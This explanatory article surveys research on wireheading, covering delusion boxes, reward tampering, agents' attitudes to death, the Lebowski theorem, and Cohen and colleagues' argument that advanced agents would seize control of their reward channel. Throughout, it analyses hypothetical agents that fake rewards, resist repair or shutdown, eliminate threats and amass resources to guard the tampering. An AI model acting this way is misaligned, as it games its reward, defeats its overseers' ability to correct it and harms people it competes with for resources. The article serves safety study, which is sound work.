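Ring and Orseau compare their reinforcement learner to a human drug user, but note that the agent "does not lose its capacity to reason or to receive information from the world". Each of its observations contains a reward and other information, and its program for the box only has to replace the reward. A robot that did this would see the litter, the caretaker and the door as clearly as before, but its reward would always be 1.

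The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can't do this. The goal-seeker's utility depends on what it observes, so it generally has to replace those observations to fake success. The predictor has to replace everything it would otherwise fail to predict. Both blind themselves to the world, and Ring and Orseau think they resemble human drug users more than the reinforcement learner does.

The agent with the crudest goal, a number in a reward channel, can satisfy that goal and still watch for danger. Agents with more sensible-sounding goals, such as reaching a target or predicting events, have to shut out the information that would warn them. The corpse in Niven's story might lead us to expect the reverse. Hibbard also notes that the delusion box is a precise analogue of the rats' electrode only for reinforcement learners. Other agents have no reward signal to stimulate, so calling their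 behaviour wireheading extends the idea.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far, an agent risked nothing by using the box, because nothing in the model could harm it. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the world, which can read and overwrite it. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs whatever code is there. Each action now includes the agent's proposed next code, and each observation includes the code the world actually returns. The agent is mortal in the sense that a change to its code could leave it unable to pursue its utility function.

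For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step when its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. It has the same horizon as the reinforcement learner. It benefits from understanding its surroundings, but only as long as it can explore safely. In one world they describe, taking action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never takes action 0 again, so it will never find out if the danger later disappears.

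By their Statement 6, the optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. The argument depends on some special conditions:

- The agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action in the world and makes the box output a reward of 0.
- The observation has room for the true reward alongside the false one, so faking the reward costs the agent no information.
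- The agent already knows how its world works and has nothing to learn.

As long as its original code is running, the agent sets the box to give a reward of 1, because any other setting would be suboptimal. Once the simpleton is running, the reward is 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is also when a survival agent gets its utility. The two agents have the same horizon, so the same behaviour is best for both.

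The reinforcement learner still wants reward, and unlike a hedonistic agent, it hasn't rewritten its utility function. But it no longer has to do any task to get that reward, so only losing control of the box can lower its score.

The equivalence depends on the simpleton's reward being 0. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the agent would get full reward whether or not its code survived, and the equivalence would fail, because these agents value survival only as a means to reward. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes this as a thought experiment in which an agent can get a larger reward than anything else would bring, but only by making itself unable to act afterwards. A utility maximiser would accept, and if it was wrong about the offer, it would be stuck with a very low payoff.

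In this model, the agent is also necessary to its own reward because it must give the box a program at every step, much as Olds's rats had to keep pressing the pedal. If the box could keep running without the agent, the agent would have less reason to survive.

Ring and Orseau believe the result extends to real reinforcement learners, which could behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances" if they had access to a delusion box. The general idea is plausible, but their argument covers a world in which the code is either perfect or useless. In a real machine, damage could leave the planner half working, or an engineer could replace the agent with one that also fakes its reward. Ring and Orseau also assume, without showing this, that an agent still learning about its world will come to behave like one that already knows it.

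### Three ways to be safe

The risk of death is a bigger problem for the agents that blind themselves. The goal-seeker has to replace its observations to fake success, but it may need them to stay alive. Ring and Orseau think it would probably either pursue its goal honestly or first reach a safe state, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment, and then use the delusion box. The box would become more attractive if pursuing the goal honestly was dangerous.

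Ring and Orseau say the prediction-seeker faces a "cruel dilemma". To live longer, it has to learn about the world, but while learning it makes prediction errors, which lower its utility. They think it may find the delusion box too appealing to leave. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, because it needs that code to learn. But keeping its code intact doesn't by itself give it new information, so they argue that it never reduces to a survival agent.

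They list the three safe states only for the goal-seeker, but the reinforcement learner could use the same methods. It wouldn't have to find safety before turning on the box, because it can fake its reward and keep watch at the same time. It could also react if the hiding place stopped being safe or the other party broke the agreement.

None of this amounts to expansion yet. A robot could hide with fewer resources than it already has, and a negotiated settlement might require it to stay small. Eliminating threats could take far more resources, depending on how many threats there are and how certain the robot wants to be.

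How far ahead an agent plans also affects whether it can defend itself. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner plans only m steps ahead, so it ignores an attack until it is m steps away, and by then it may be too late to build a defence.

### What death is worth

In Statement 6, becoming a simpleton brings a reward of 0, the lowest possible, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that an agent's behavior toward death depends heavily on where death falls on the reward scale.

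The probabilities AIXI gives to all possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing output, and no algorithm can remove them all. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent behaves as if it had a 3% chance of dying at that step.

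Their Theorem 5 proves that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this is equivalent to a 3% chance of entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. The agent calculates value by multiplying each possible reward by its probability and adding the results. An observation that never arrives adds nothing to the sum, just as a reward of 0 would. The agent therefore implicitly assigns death a value of 0.

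Two further theorems describe an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it immediately (Theorem 7). If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). In both cases, Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value.

Normally, subtracting 1 from every reward makes no difference to an agent's choices, because every plan loses the same amount. But death stays at 0 when the other values fall. The effect is easy to see with the office robot, using the earlier figures and a discount factor of 0.99 per minute:

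| What happens | Value with rewards from 0 to 1 | Value with rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph is already up and stays up | 100 | 0 |
| The robot spends ten minutes taping it up, and it stays up | about 90 | about −10 |
| The robot cleans honestly | 60 | −40 |
| Something destroys the robot now | 0 | 0 |

With rewards from 0 to 1, the wireheaded robot would lose 100 in reward if destroyed, so it avoids destruction, as Theorem 7 requires. With rewards from −1 to 0, the most it can get by surviving is 0, the same as if it were destroyed, so it has no reason to avoid destruction or to seek it.

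Neither theorem covers that last case. The proof of Theorem 8 requires every reward to be below 0, and this robot's reward is 0. Theorem 7 allows a reward of 0 but requires some action to have a nonzero value. If the robot's reward stays at 0 whatever it does, every action has a value of 0, so the robot is indifferent to death, unlike the agent in Theorem 8, which seeks it. Martin and colleagues leave such situations out because the agent has no interesting decision to make.

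The robot loses nothing if it is destroyed, but it does lose if it is repaired. If a caretaker took down the photograph and made the robot clean again, it would fall from 0 to −40. It would therefore resist repair, and might destroy itself to avoid it. A robot with the same scale that hadn't yet put up the photograph would prefer immediate destruction to both taping and cleaning, so it might never wirehead.

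Most threats are uncertain, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with a chance of death. An agent can repeatedly choose action 1 for a reward of 1, or action 2 for a reward of 2 with a 50% chance of dying before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the values become −2 and −1/3, and the agent prefers action 2, which will probably kill it.

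Martin and colleagues suggest using this effect as a safety measure. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further, and nobody would have to specify a forbidden level of ability for it to detect. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to die would be hard. Wireheading could also defeat the measure, because the agent would no longer have a reason to die if it first found an easy way to fix its reward at 0.

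### An agent that has never died

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate the danger from experience, and Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate falls the longer it survives. Suppose the agent is undecided between two worlds that are identical except that in one it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each minute, and in the other it has none. Every minute it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.99. If the odds start even, after 500 minutes they are about 1 to 150.

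Only the robot's own destruction could move the odds the other way, and the robot can't learn from that. By Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to 0 along the path it follows, even if the true chance never changes. But AIXI can still assign a high chance of death to actions it has never taken. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, for example, it has no evidence that jumping off would be safe.

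A wireheaded agent defends itself only against dangers it believes in. If it learned like AIXI, over a long life it would become complacent about hazards it had repeatedly survived but stay cautious about things it had never tried. Statement 6 avoids this problem by assuming that the agent knows its environment from the start.

Wyeth and Hutter question the premise behind all of this, since they know of no strong argument that the shortfall in AIXI's probabilities tends to match a chance of death. The shortfall may only mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, leaving it ignorant of what comes next. They consider an agent that responds to this ignorance by assuming the worst future its rewards allow.

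If the lowest possible reward is 0, this makes no difference, because the worst future is an endless run of zeros, worth the same as death. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst future is −1 at every step, so the agent would no longer welcome the shortfall. Their formula implies that moving the whole reward scale up or down wouldn't change this agent's choices. In the example with two actions, the worst that could follow the silence is a reward of 1 at every step, the same as the safe action gives. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, so the agent takes the risk.

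Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They also generalise AIXI so that a designer can assign a utility directly to a history that ends. If a history's end is interpreted as the agent's death, the designer could then decide how much a wireheaded agent would lose by dying, whatever its reward scale.

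## When would wireheading leave an agent with no reason to act?

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner behaves like a survival agent because it can still lose its future reward. A wireheaded agent would have no reason to act only if the corruption also removed that risk from its calculations, so that its planner rated every course of action equally.

### Overwriting the return

Suppose the office robot has taped up its photograph and now receives a reward of 1 every minute. Its return is still a sum over future minutes, so its planner has to predict whether the photograph will stay up. If it expects a 0.1% chance each minute that the caretaker will take the photograph down and leave it with no reward ever after, its return is not 100 but

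1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 91

A door lock that cut the chance to 0.01% a minute would raise the return to about 99, so the robot has a reason to fit one. Faking a larger reward wouldn't change this, because the possible loss would grow in proportion.

The strongest argument for inertness is that a clever reinforcement learner would go beyond the reward for each step and overwrite the return, the total its planner uses to compare plans, with the largest number the machine can hold. For an ordinary 64-bit whole number, that is about 9 × 10¹⁸. The planner would then give the same value to fitting the lock, leaving the door open and letting the caretaker pull the plug. No action would score higher than any other, so the robot would have no reason to defend itself or acquire anything.

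People who make this argument add that a designer couldn't prevent the overwrite with a penalty. The reward function might subtract points whenever the robot touches its own code, but the penalty affects the robot's planning only through the return, which the robot would have replaced with a constant. They also reject Omohundro's claim that such an agent would protect its reward function. In their view, a reinforcement learner tries to maximize a number, however the machine computes it, so it evaluates the future as a hedonistic agent does.

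One objection is that the robot can never be certain the overwrite will work. If it is 99.9% sure, it could still improve its odds by running more checks, and it might take over every computer it can reach to run them. Defenders of the argument answer that the overwrite would replace the certainty estimate too, because probabilities affect a plan's value only through the calculation of expected return, which the overwrite replaces with a constant.

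This answer is right only after a successful overwrite. Before that, the robot's planner still works and can give it reason to prepare. If it values the overwrite at 9 × 10¹⁸, raising the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% adds about 8 × 10¹⁵, while an unending run of perfect floors is worth 100. Only discounting would limit its preparations. With γ at 0.99, a minute's delay reduces the overwrite's value by 1%, so the robot wouldn't spend even a minute to gain 0.09%. A robot with γ extremely close to 1 might spend years preparing. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes a reward maximiser that neutralises every intelligent threat before it takes control of its reward, and an agent could do the same before becoming inert.

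One proponent of the overwriting argument later withdrew most of it, persuaded that reinforcement learning does not make an agent aim for reward. That doubt is about which agents training produces, so it doesn't settle what an agent would do if it did aim for return.

### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made the best-known argument that a wireheaded AI would be inert. In a tweet that *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes as tongue-in-cheek, he claimed that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Bach was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth, and then space, into paperclip factories. If Bach is right, the AI would notice that it could stop caring about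 paperclips much more easily than it could make them.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. Its smart machines consider whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it, and some pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone.

Bach developed the claim in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a talk at the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. His example is a monk who spends 20 years learning to generate every possible pleasure in his own mind and decides that children are too much work. Such people leave no offspring, so evolution selects against them. Bach suspects that this is why people tend to be stupid about the things they want most. An AI would not have been shaped by this selection. Its designers might secure its reward function with cryptography, but Bach doubts that this would still work once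 the AI "can hold a soldering iron to its own brain".

Bach offers no proof, and his conclusion depends heavily on the words "bother" and "harder". A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post meant to state the argument as charitably as possible, asks whether it assumes a lazy AI. A reward maximiser avoids effort only if the effort reduces its reward. The office robot would still prefer taping up the photograph to cleaning, even if taping it up were exhausting.

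Even if Bach's rule is true, it excludes only tasks harder than the hack, and locking a door may be much easier than that. The rule also becomes less reassuring as designers make the hack harder. If breaking the cryptography took a data centre full of computers, seizing a data centre would be part of the hack, and the rule gives no reason to expect the AI to hold back.

*The Lebowski Theorem* defends the claim better, by challenging Omohundro's example of a chess machine that refuses to inflate its count of wins. The post argues that if the designers reward the machine for the count, it has no reason to care what they meant by it. And if they can define winning well enough that the machine rejects every way of cheating, they should also be able to define not harming people. The post replies on behalf of safety researchers that designers will have many chances to get a goal wrong, and any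 one failure could be catastrophic.

A commenter's remark suggests a stronger reply. The machine might acquire a goal that only correlates with its reward, and fill the universe with chessboards piled high with tiny pieces. It would reject a false count because its goal concerns objects in the world. But its designers would still have failed to define a goal for it, so its resistance to cheating is not evidence that they could have made it safe.

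Another commenter describes how an agent could stop acting without corrupting anything. A paperclip maximiser might conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop. No action could raise the total, so its planner would have no more reason to act than one whose return had been overwritten.

### Hackable rewards as protection

If Bach's claim were true, an easily hacked reward might protect people. An AI in training would hack its reward as soon as it was clever enough, and would then gain nothing from becoming more intelligent. Some people interested in AI safety have proposed that hackable rewards act as such a safety valve. If they are right, research that secures the reward channel or makes AIs uninterested in tampering would remove this protection, so moderate progress in safety could be more dangerous than very little.

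Opponents reply that the AI would still need to guard its hacked reward, because the operators could shut it down or repair the reward. It would be safest if nobody was left who could interfere. Defenders of the valve answer that the AI could more easily hack its *expectation operator*, the part of the planner that averages over possible futures, so that it predicts a 100% chance of survival. They see no reason why an AI willing to fake its reward wouldn't fake this prediction too.

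The answer depends on which expectations the robot uses to decide. Suppose the robot's photograph is already up, and it considers editing its beliefs so that it expects the caretaker never to come. After the edit, it would see no point in a lock and would estimate its return at 100. But it has to decide before the edit, using the beliefs it has now. By those beliefs, it can expect about 91 if it edits them and fits no lock, and about 99 if it keeps them and fits the lock, provided that fitting the lock doesn't reduce its reward. The robot should therefore leave its beliefs alone, even if editing them would be much easier than fitting a lock.

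The same test applies to overwriting the return. If the photograph isn't up yet, a robot with no reason to clean might find the floor clear only 10% of the time. The overwrite is then worth about 10 by the robot's present estimate, far less than cleaning or using the photograph. If the photograph is already up and nothing threatens it, losing the ability to plan doesn't make the robot worse off, so it would have no reason to either avoid or seek the overwrite.

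A badly designed planner could get a different answer. Many learning algorithms value an action as the immediate reward plus γ times a stored estimate for the next situation. If the robot plans with its prediction of what that stored estimate will be after the overwrite, it values the overwrite at almost 9 × 10¹⁸, far more than any other action. The robot is then judging the plan by its future forecasts, much as the hedonistic agent judges plans by its future goals. A designer can avoid the problem by having the planner use its current estimates, but those estimates must also cover situations in which the robot's own memory is corrupt, or the planner won't detect what is wrong with the plan.

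Part of the disagreement about the valve comes from treating reward maximisers and utility maximisers as the same thing. Only a reward maximiser gains from faking its reward, and it can predict that it will get more reward if nobody can undo the change. Neither agent has a reason to deliberately corrupt its own forecasts.

Tomasik speculates that agents may often avoid wireheading, either because they are too dumb to know how or because they are smart enough to see that it would defeat their present goals. Wireheading would leave such agents with no reason to act only if their ability fell between those two levels. A reward maximiser would still be tempted to fake its reward as it became more capable, but it would also still be able to protect the faked reward.

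An agent might still disable its planner by accident. For example, a robot might get reward for the number of blue pixels its camera sees. Holding a blue screen in front of the camera would leave its planner working, just as the photograph does for the office robot. But the robot might not know that a program running on a nearby computer is its own mind. If it notices that its reward is high whenever a certain number in the program is large, it might set that number to the maximum. If the number was its own expected utility, the robot could no longer tell good plans from bad ones.

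Short-sightedness could have a similar effect. If an agent valued the current through one of its own wires and planned far ahead, it would store as much energy as possible to keep the wire supplied. If it cared only about the next second, it might run a high voltage through itself and burn out. Some designs would therefore destroy themselves, but a developer would have to build one of them before building a more patient agent.

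An agent with no reason to prefer any action may still act. It does whatever its tie-breaking rule selects, which could be the first action on a list or a random one, and any programs it started earlier keep running. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes agents that choose actions by predicting future rewards from *model-free* agents, which may or may not plan ahead. A model-free agent could act on trained habits without consulting an estimate of return, in which case overwriting the estimate would leave those habits unchanged.

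### Replacing the machines that stop

Developers would have no use for an idle AI, so they would switch it off, make its reward harder to hack and try again. If 90% of capable designs fell idle, ten independent attempts would still have a 65% chance of producing at least one system that acted, and 22 attempts would have a 90% chance. Developers would probably succeed sooner, because they would learn from each failure what to fix. They would also have commercial reasons to fix it, whatever safety researchers advised, so nobody could rely on wireheading to keep AI systems idle.

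This selection argument is strong evidence against relying on idleness for protection, but much weaker evidence that the system that finally acts will be a wirehead with plans to expand. Developers would be selecting for useful work, so a system could pass because it never tampered with its reward, or because it tampered and kept working to avoid scrutiny. Continuing to work would serve such a wirehead better than pretending to be stupid, as Lem's machines do to be left in peace.

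A wirehead that foresaw its own replacement might find another way to stop working, by delegating to a second AI. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* expects an AI that simply hacks its reward to be turned off within a few days. If it first made another AI to keep that reward high, it could sit idle at maximum reward until the sun burned out, though the second AI would have a great deal of work to do.

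### Wireheading and the silent sky

The *Fermi paradox* is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy seems to have so many places where they could arise. If intelligent beings reliably wireheaded and then lost interest in the world, that would explain it. In Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggests that aliens get addicted to computer games and forget to send radio signals or colonise space, rather than blowing themselves up. He argues that evolved minds pursue indirect cues of biological fitness instead of fitness itself, which leaves them vulnerable to fake cues. He compares such aliens to a rat pressing a bar to stimulate its own brain, in a passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Hey, Is Anyone Out There?*

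*Authenticity and the Fermi paradox* (2010) suggests that beings who had retreated into virtual worlds might also reprogram their goals so that they would never want to leave. But the post grants that the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of alien civilizations is that we are the first technological species. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger warn that new ways to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre could lead people to stop taking part in external activities.

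Miller raises the best objection to his own theory in Prospect, where he acknowledges that personality varies and is partly heritable, so some lineages might resist the temptation and last longer. He expects them to evolve more self-control and a horror of virtual entertainment. If only one individual in a thousand resisted, the population would return to its old size after ten doublings. Wireheading could therefore explain why we have not heard from other civilisations only if practically everyone in every one of them succumbed and never recovered.

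This objection is weaker for a single AI with no rivals or offspring, because selection can't act on it. Such an AI could stay idle indefinitely. But the lack of any sign of alien civilizations is poor evidence that wireheaded AIs do fall idle, since we would also see nothing if no one had ever built one or if there were no aliens.

### Which corruptions stop the planner

Everitt and colleagues did not settle whether an agent that had set its utility function to "return 1" would resist attempts to change it. The answer depends on how the agent's planner scores what happens after someone interferes.

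Suppose the chess program, with γ at 0.9, has already installed "return 1". Its programmers will restore the original function after ten steps, and the program will then average 0.6 a step as before. A hedonistic program scores the later steps by the restored function, so it values this future at about 8.6, compared with 10 without the repair, and has a reason to prevent the repair. A realistic program scores every step by its current function, "return 1", so it gets 10 either way and has no reason to resist.

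Even the realistic program has a reason to avoid shutdown if it counts 1 only for steps when it is still running, because a shutdown after ten steps leaves it with a total of about 6.5. It would have nothing to gain or lose only if its function gave the same total to every history, including those that end early. A realistic program wouldn't install such a function on purpose, so it would have to come from a fault, an intruder or the program's training.

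A planner that values future reward therefore has good reason to corrupt its reward in ways that leave it able to plan, and usually no reason to do so in ways that would make it inert.

| Corrupted part | What the planner still compares | Behaviour that follows | Would an agent that values future reward choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input signal | Future rewards, which now depend on how long the fake lasts | Guards the fake and itself if it foresees a threat it can reduce | Yes, if the fake pays more than honest work |
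| Reward for each step | How many future steps will pay the top reward | The same, however large the fake reward is | Yes, if the planner treats the reward function as part of its surroundings |
| Utility function | Nothing, if every history now gets the same total; otherwise, how long the agent or its new function will last | No motive to act in the first case, self-defence in the second | Only if it judges the future by the function it will have then |
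| Estimated return | Nothing, because every plan has the same value | Arbitrary actions or old habits, with no motive for defence | Not if its current estimates show that it would lose reward; if nothing threatens a faked reward, it is indifferent |
| Belief in its own safety | Future rewards, with no allowance for interference | Still seeks reward, but sees no point in guarding it | Not if its current beliefs show a threat worth guarding against |

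## How far would an agent expand to protect its reward?

A robot that tapes a photograph over its camera to get reward has a reason to lock the door so that nobody removes the photograph, but it may have no reason to buy the power company or fortify the office. People who expect a wireheaded agent to go that far usually have one of three motives in mind: storing a larger reward, making the present reward safer, or gaining enough power that nobody can undo the tampering. The distinction matters because capping the reward removes the first motive but not the second.

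### A larger number

If the robot's reward had no upper limit, it could fake the largest number its memory can hold, rather than 1 a minute, then get more memory to hold a larger one. A capable machine might take over other computers for this, and then start turning other things into computers. Yampolskiy describes the extreme case, a machine that converts the matter of the universe into memory.

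A block of n bits can store a number as large as 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra bit roughly doubles the maximum. If the robot added one bit a minute, its fake reward would double every minute, while discounting at γ = 0.99 would take off only 1% a minute. The total discounted reward, 1 + 2γ + (2γ)² + …, grows without limit for any γ of at least one half, so even a fairly impatient robot would always gain by adding more bits.

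In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term *infrastructure profusion* for an outcome in which an agent converts much of the reachable universe into equipment for serving its goal. He applies the term to wireheaded agents too, which he expects to spend every available resource on enlarging the reward signal, prolonging it or protecting it from disruption.

The wish for a larger number is the weakest part of that case. Ordinary programs read a reward from a slot of fixed size, such as 64 bits, and memory elsewhere in the machine adds nothing to it. To use more, the robot would have to rewrite the code that reads the slot. If its planner scores futures with the current code, a longer number won't raise the score. If the robot can change how it reads numbers, it doesn't need more memory, because it could read the same 64 bits as a larger number. An agent has a reason to turn a planet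 into memory only if it accepts numbers of any length but keeps to one way of writing them.

A designer can rule out even that agent by having the planner treat every reward above 1 as 1. But Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner has rewards capped at 1 and still behaves like a survival agent. A cap on each reward also doesn't limit the number of rewards. If the planner counts steps rather than seconds, the robot could move to a computer twice as fast and collect twice as many rewards before the caretaker's next visit.

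### What safety is worth

With its reward at the cap, the robot can improve its prospects only by keeping the fake in place for longer. Suppose that in each minute there is a chance h, the *hazard*, that something ends the reward for good. The robot gets 1 now. With probability 1 − h it is in the same position a minute later, when everything counts for γ times as much. The value V of its situation therefore satisfies

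V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V

so that

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

The figures below use invented hazards to show how the formula behaves. They don't estimate the danger to any real machine.

| Chance of losing the reward each minute | Value if γ = 0.99 | Value if γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 91 | about 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100 | about 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | about 100 | about 909,000 |
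| None | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Cutting the hazard from one in a thousand to one in a million adds about 9 to the impatient robot's value, and further cuts would add almost nothing. The same cut multiplies the patient robot's value by 500, and further cuts could still double it. The value is approximately 1/((1 − γ) + h), where h is the hazard, so extra protection adds little once h is much smaller than 1 − γ.

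The patient robot's discount factor of 0.999999 per minute corresponds to planning over about a million minutes, or only a little under two years. A robot that planned over a century would have reason to guard against dangers roughly fifty times rarer.

AI safety researcher Michael Cohen and Hutter extend this reasoning in an article for The Conversation. They describe an agent that gets its reward through a camera and whose reward can never exceed 1. They argue that more energy can always reduce the risk of an asteroid, a cosmic ray, a meddling human or anything else damaging the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around it.

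In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen says that if an agent could raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would choose the actions that did so. If failure meant losing the whole million years of reward, and the agent didn't discount future reward at all, that increase would be worth about eleven months of full reward.

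The agent would make the effort because it has no other use for the resources. A paperclip maximiser has to choose between making steel into a fence and making it into paperclips, and at some point another paperclip is worth more than another length of fence. A wireheaded agent at its maximum reward never faces that choice, because steel can change its return only by protecting it. The agent would therefore keep adding defences even though it has everything it wants, and if defence doesn't reduce its reward, even the impatient robot should take every improvement it can get.

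Human wireheads offer only modest support for the idea that an agent would expand to protect its reward. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler points out that a pleasurable state may take effort to maintain, and that heroin addicts who need money for their habit may turn to crime and violence. This is evidence against the view that wireheads would be idle. But an addict who has stolen enough for the week has little reason to secure a supply for the next century, so the comparison suggests ongoing maintenance more than long-term expansion.

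### The box and the camera

The article in The Conversation summarises a longer argument that Cohen and Hutter made with Michael Osborne in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already reviewed the case that AIXI and similar learners would seek arbitrary power to intervene in their own reward. The 2022 paper sets out conditions under which any sufficiently advanced agent, planning over the long term in a world it has to learn about, would do the same.

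Its main example is a magic box that always displays an accurate rating, between 0 and 1, of how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. They hope the agent will learn to improve the world.

But the agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. The reward could equal the number on the box (what Cohen calls the *distal model*) or the number the camera records (the *proximal model*). The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward will match the paper, so it will drop the distal model. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera records and keep anyone from interfering.

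The box is right by definition, so the designers in this example avoid the common mistake of measuring the wrong thing. Their design still goes wrong because any measurement has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and the agent can learn that the channel determines its reward.

In an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates the paper's six assumptions and gives odds that each will fail. He deliberately errs towards optimism, so these are the odds he would concede to an opponent rather than the ones he believes. They apply to a future in which at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to prevent the argument from applying to them.

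| Assumption about an advanced agent | Cohen's concession |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about how its world works at least as well as a person does | 10% chance of failing for at least 5% of agents |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | 40% chance of failing for at least 40% |
| It doesn't start out with a strong bias against the proximal model | 25% chance of failing for at least 35% |
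| It can test the two models cheaply | 30% chance of failing for at least 30% |
| With enough options, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument could rule out | 15% chance of failing for at least 10% |
| It can beat a weaker agent at a game, if winning is possible | 5% chance of failing for at least 1% |

Cohen also allows a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption. After adding the chances that governments or others stop these agents, or that hardly anyone runs one carelessly, he arrives at a survival probability of at most 61%. Much of that total comes from guesses about politics, such as which countries would ban such agents. The individual odds are more useful because they show where he thinks his argument is most likely to fail.

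### Would the agent care about the camera?

The most basic objection is that an agent trained with rewards isn't necessarily trying to get reward. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* treats the belief that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers as a damaging mistake. Its author once held that belief and regrets spending thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking as a result.

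Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to work out what earns reward and the rest to earn it. Critics on Twitter answered that people do this by starting with ideas of what success looks like and updating them. Cohen thinks this is the same process, because forming ideas about success and testing them against the score amounts to deliberately optimising reward.

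The critics also pointed out that people don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine. Cohen answers that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, because some of their drives, such as sexual attraction, are innate rather than learned from reward. We can therefore infer little from people about a machine whose goals all come from reward.

Cohen's video game example shows that a capable agent must be able to find out what a new task rewards, but not that the agent values reward for its own sake. It might pursue a high score to get something else it wants, as people do. Cohen also argues that an agent that had succeeded in new games by finding out what was rewarded and pursuing it would consider this strategy elsewhere and find that it worked there too. That is plausible if the agent already judges its strategies by reward, but critics dispute whether training produces such an agent.

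An agent that does care about reward might still never seriously consider that its reward depends on what the camera sees. Cohen accepts this for a program that has only played chess. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records wins, and the program can hardly tell which is right by making chess moves. He expects this bias toward the simpler hypothesis to disappear in agents that work in the real world, because an agent that has to understand cameras and computers for its job already has most of what it needs to form the proximal model.

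One of Cohen's interviewers suggested teaching the agent that the sheet of paper doesn't count. The designers could hold up the paper during training and press a button that marks the reward as invalid. But the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. Cohen told Hear This Idea that enough such complications might make the proximal model too unwieldy for the agent to consider, and that he would like people to find out whether they do. This seems to be one of the more promising ways to challenge the argument, since it requires only that the right hypothesis be much simpler than the wrong one.

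### Would it run the test?

Whether the agent tests the two models depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the office robot earns 0.6 a minute honestly, gives the proximal model a 10% chance of being true, and would lose one minute's reward by testing it. With γ at 0.99, learning that the model is true would raise the robot's value from 60 to about 100, so the test gains about 4 on average and loses 0.6. With γ at 0.5, the two values are 1.2 and 2. The average gain is then 0.04, which is less than the 0.6 lost, so the robot doesn't run the test.

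Cohen agrees that his argument doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, or to an agent he designed to be pessimistic about the unfamiliar. But he expects many developers to want long-term planning. He also thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that every test would lose the agent too much reward, because a brilliant agent would have a vast number of possible tests to choose from. The test with the paper could alarm the operators, though, so the expected loss has to include the chance that somebody notices.

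In his essay, Cohen admits that the paper should have stated separately that a test must be possible. If an agent stops seeing its rewards after training and knows this, no experiment can distinguish the two models. An agent that gave some weight to both would try to satisfy both. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources to protecting it, and devote vast resources to improving the world so that the number on the box went up. It would still seek a great deal of power, but unlike the fully wireheaded agent, it would have another use for its resources and so a reason not to put them all into protecting the 1.

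### Would it win?

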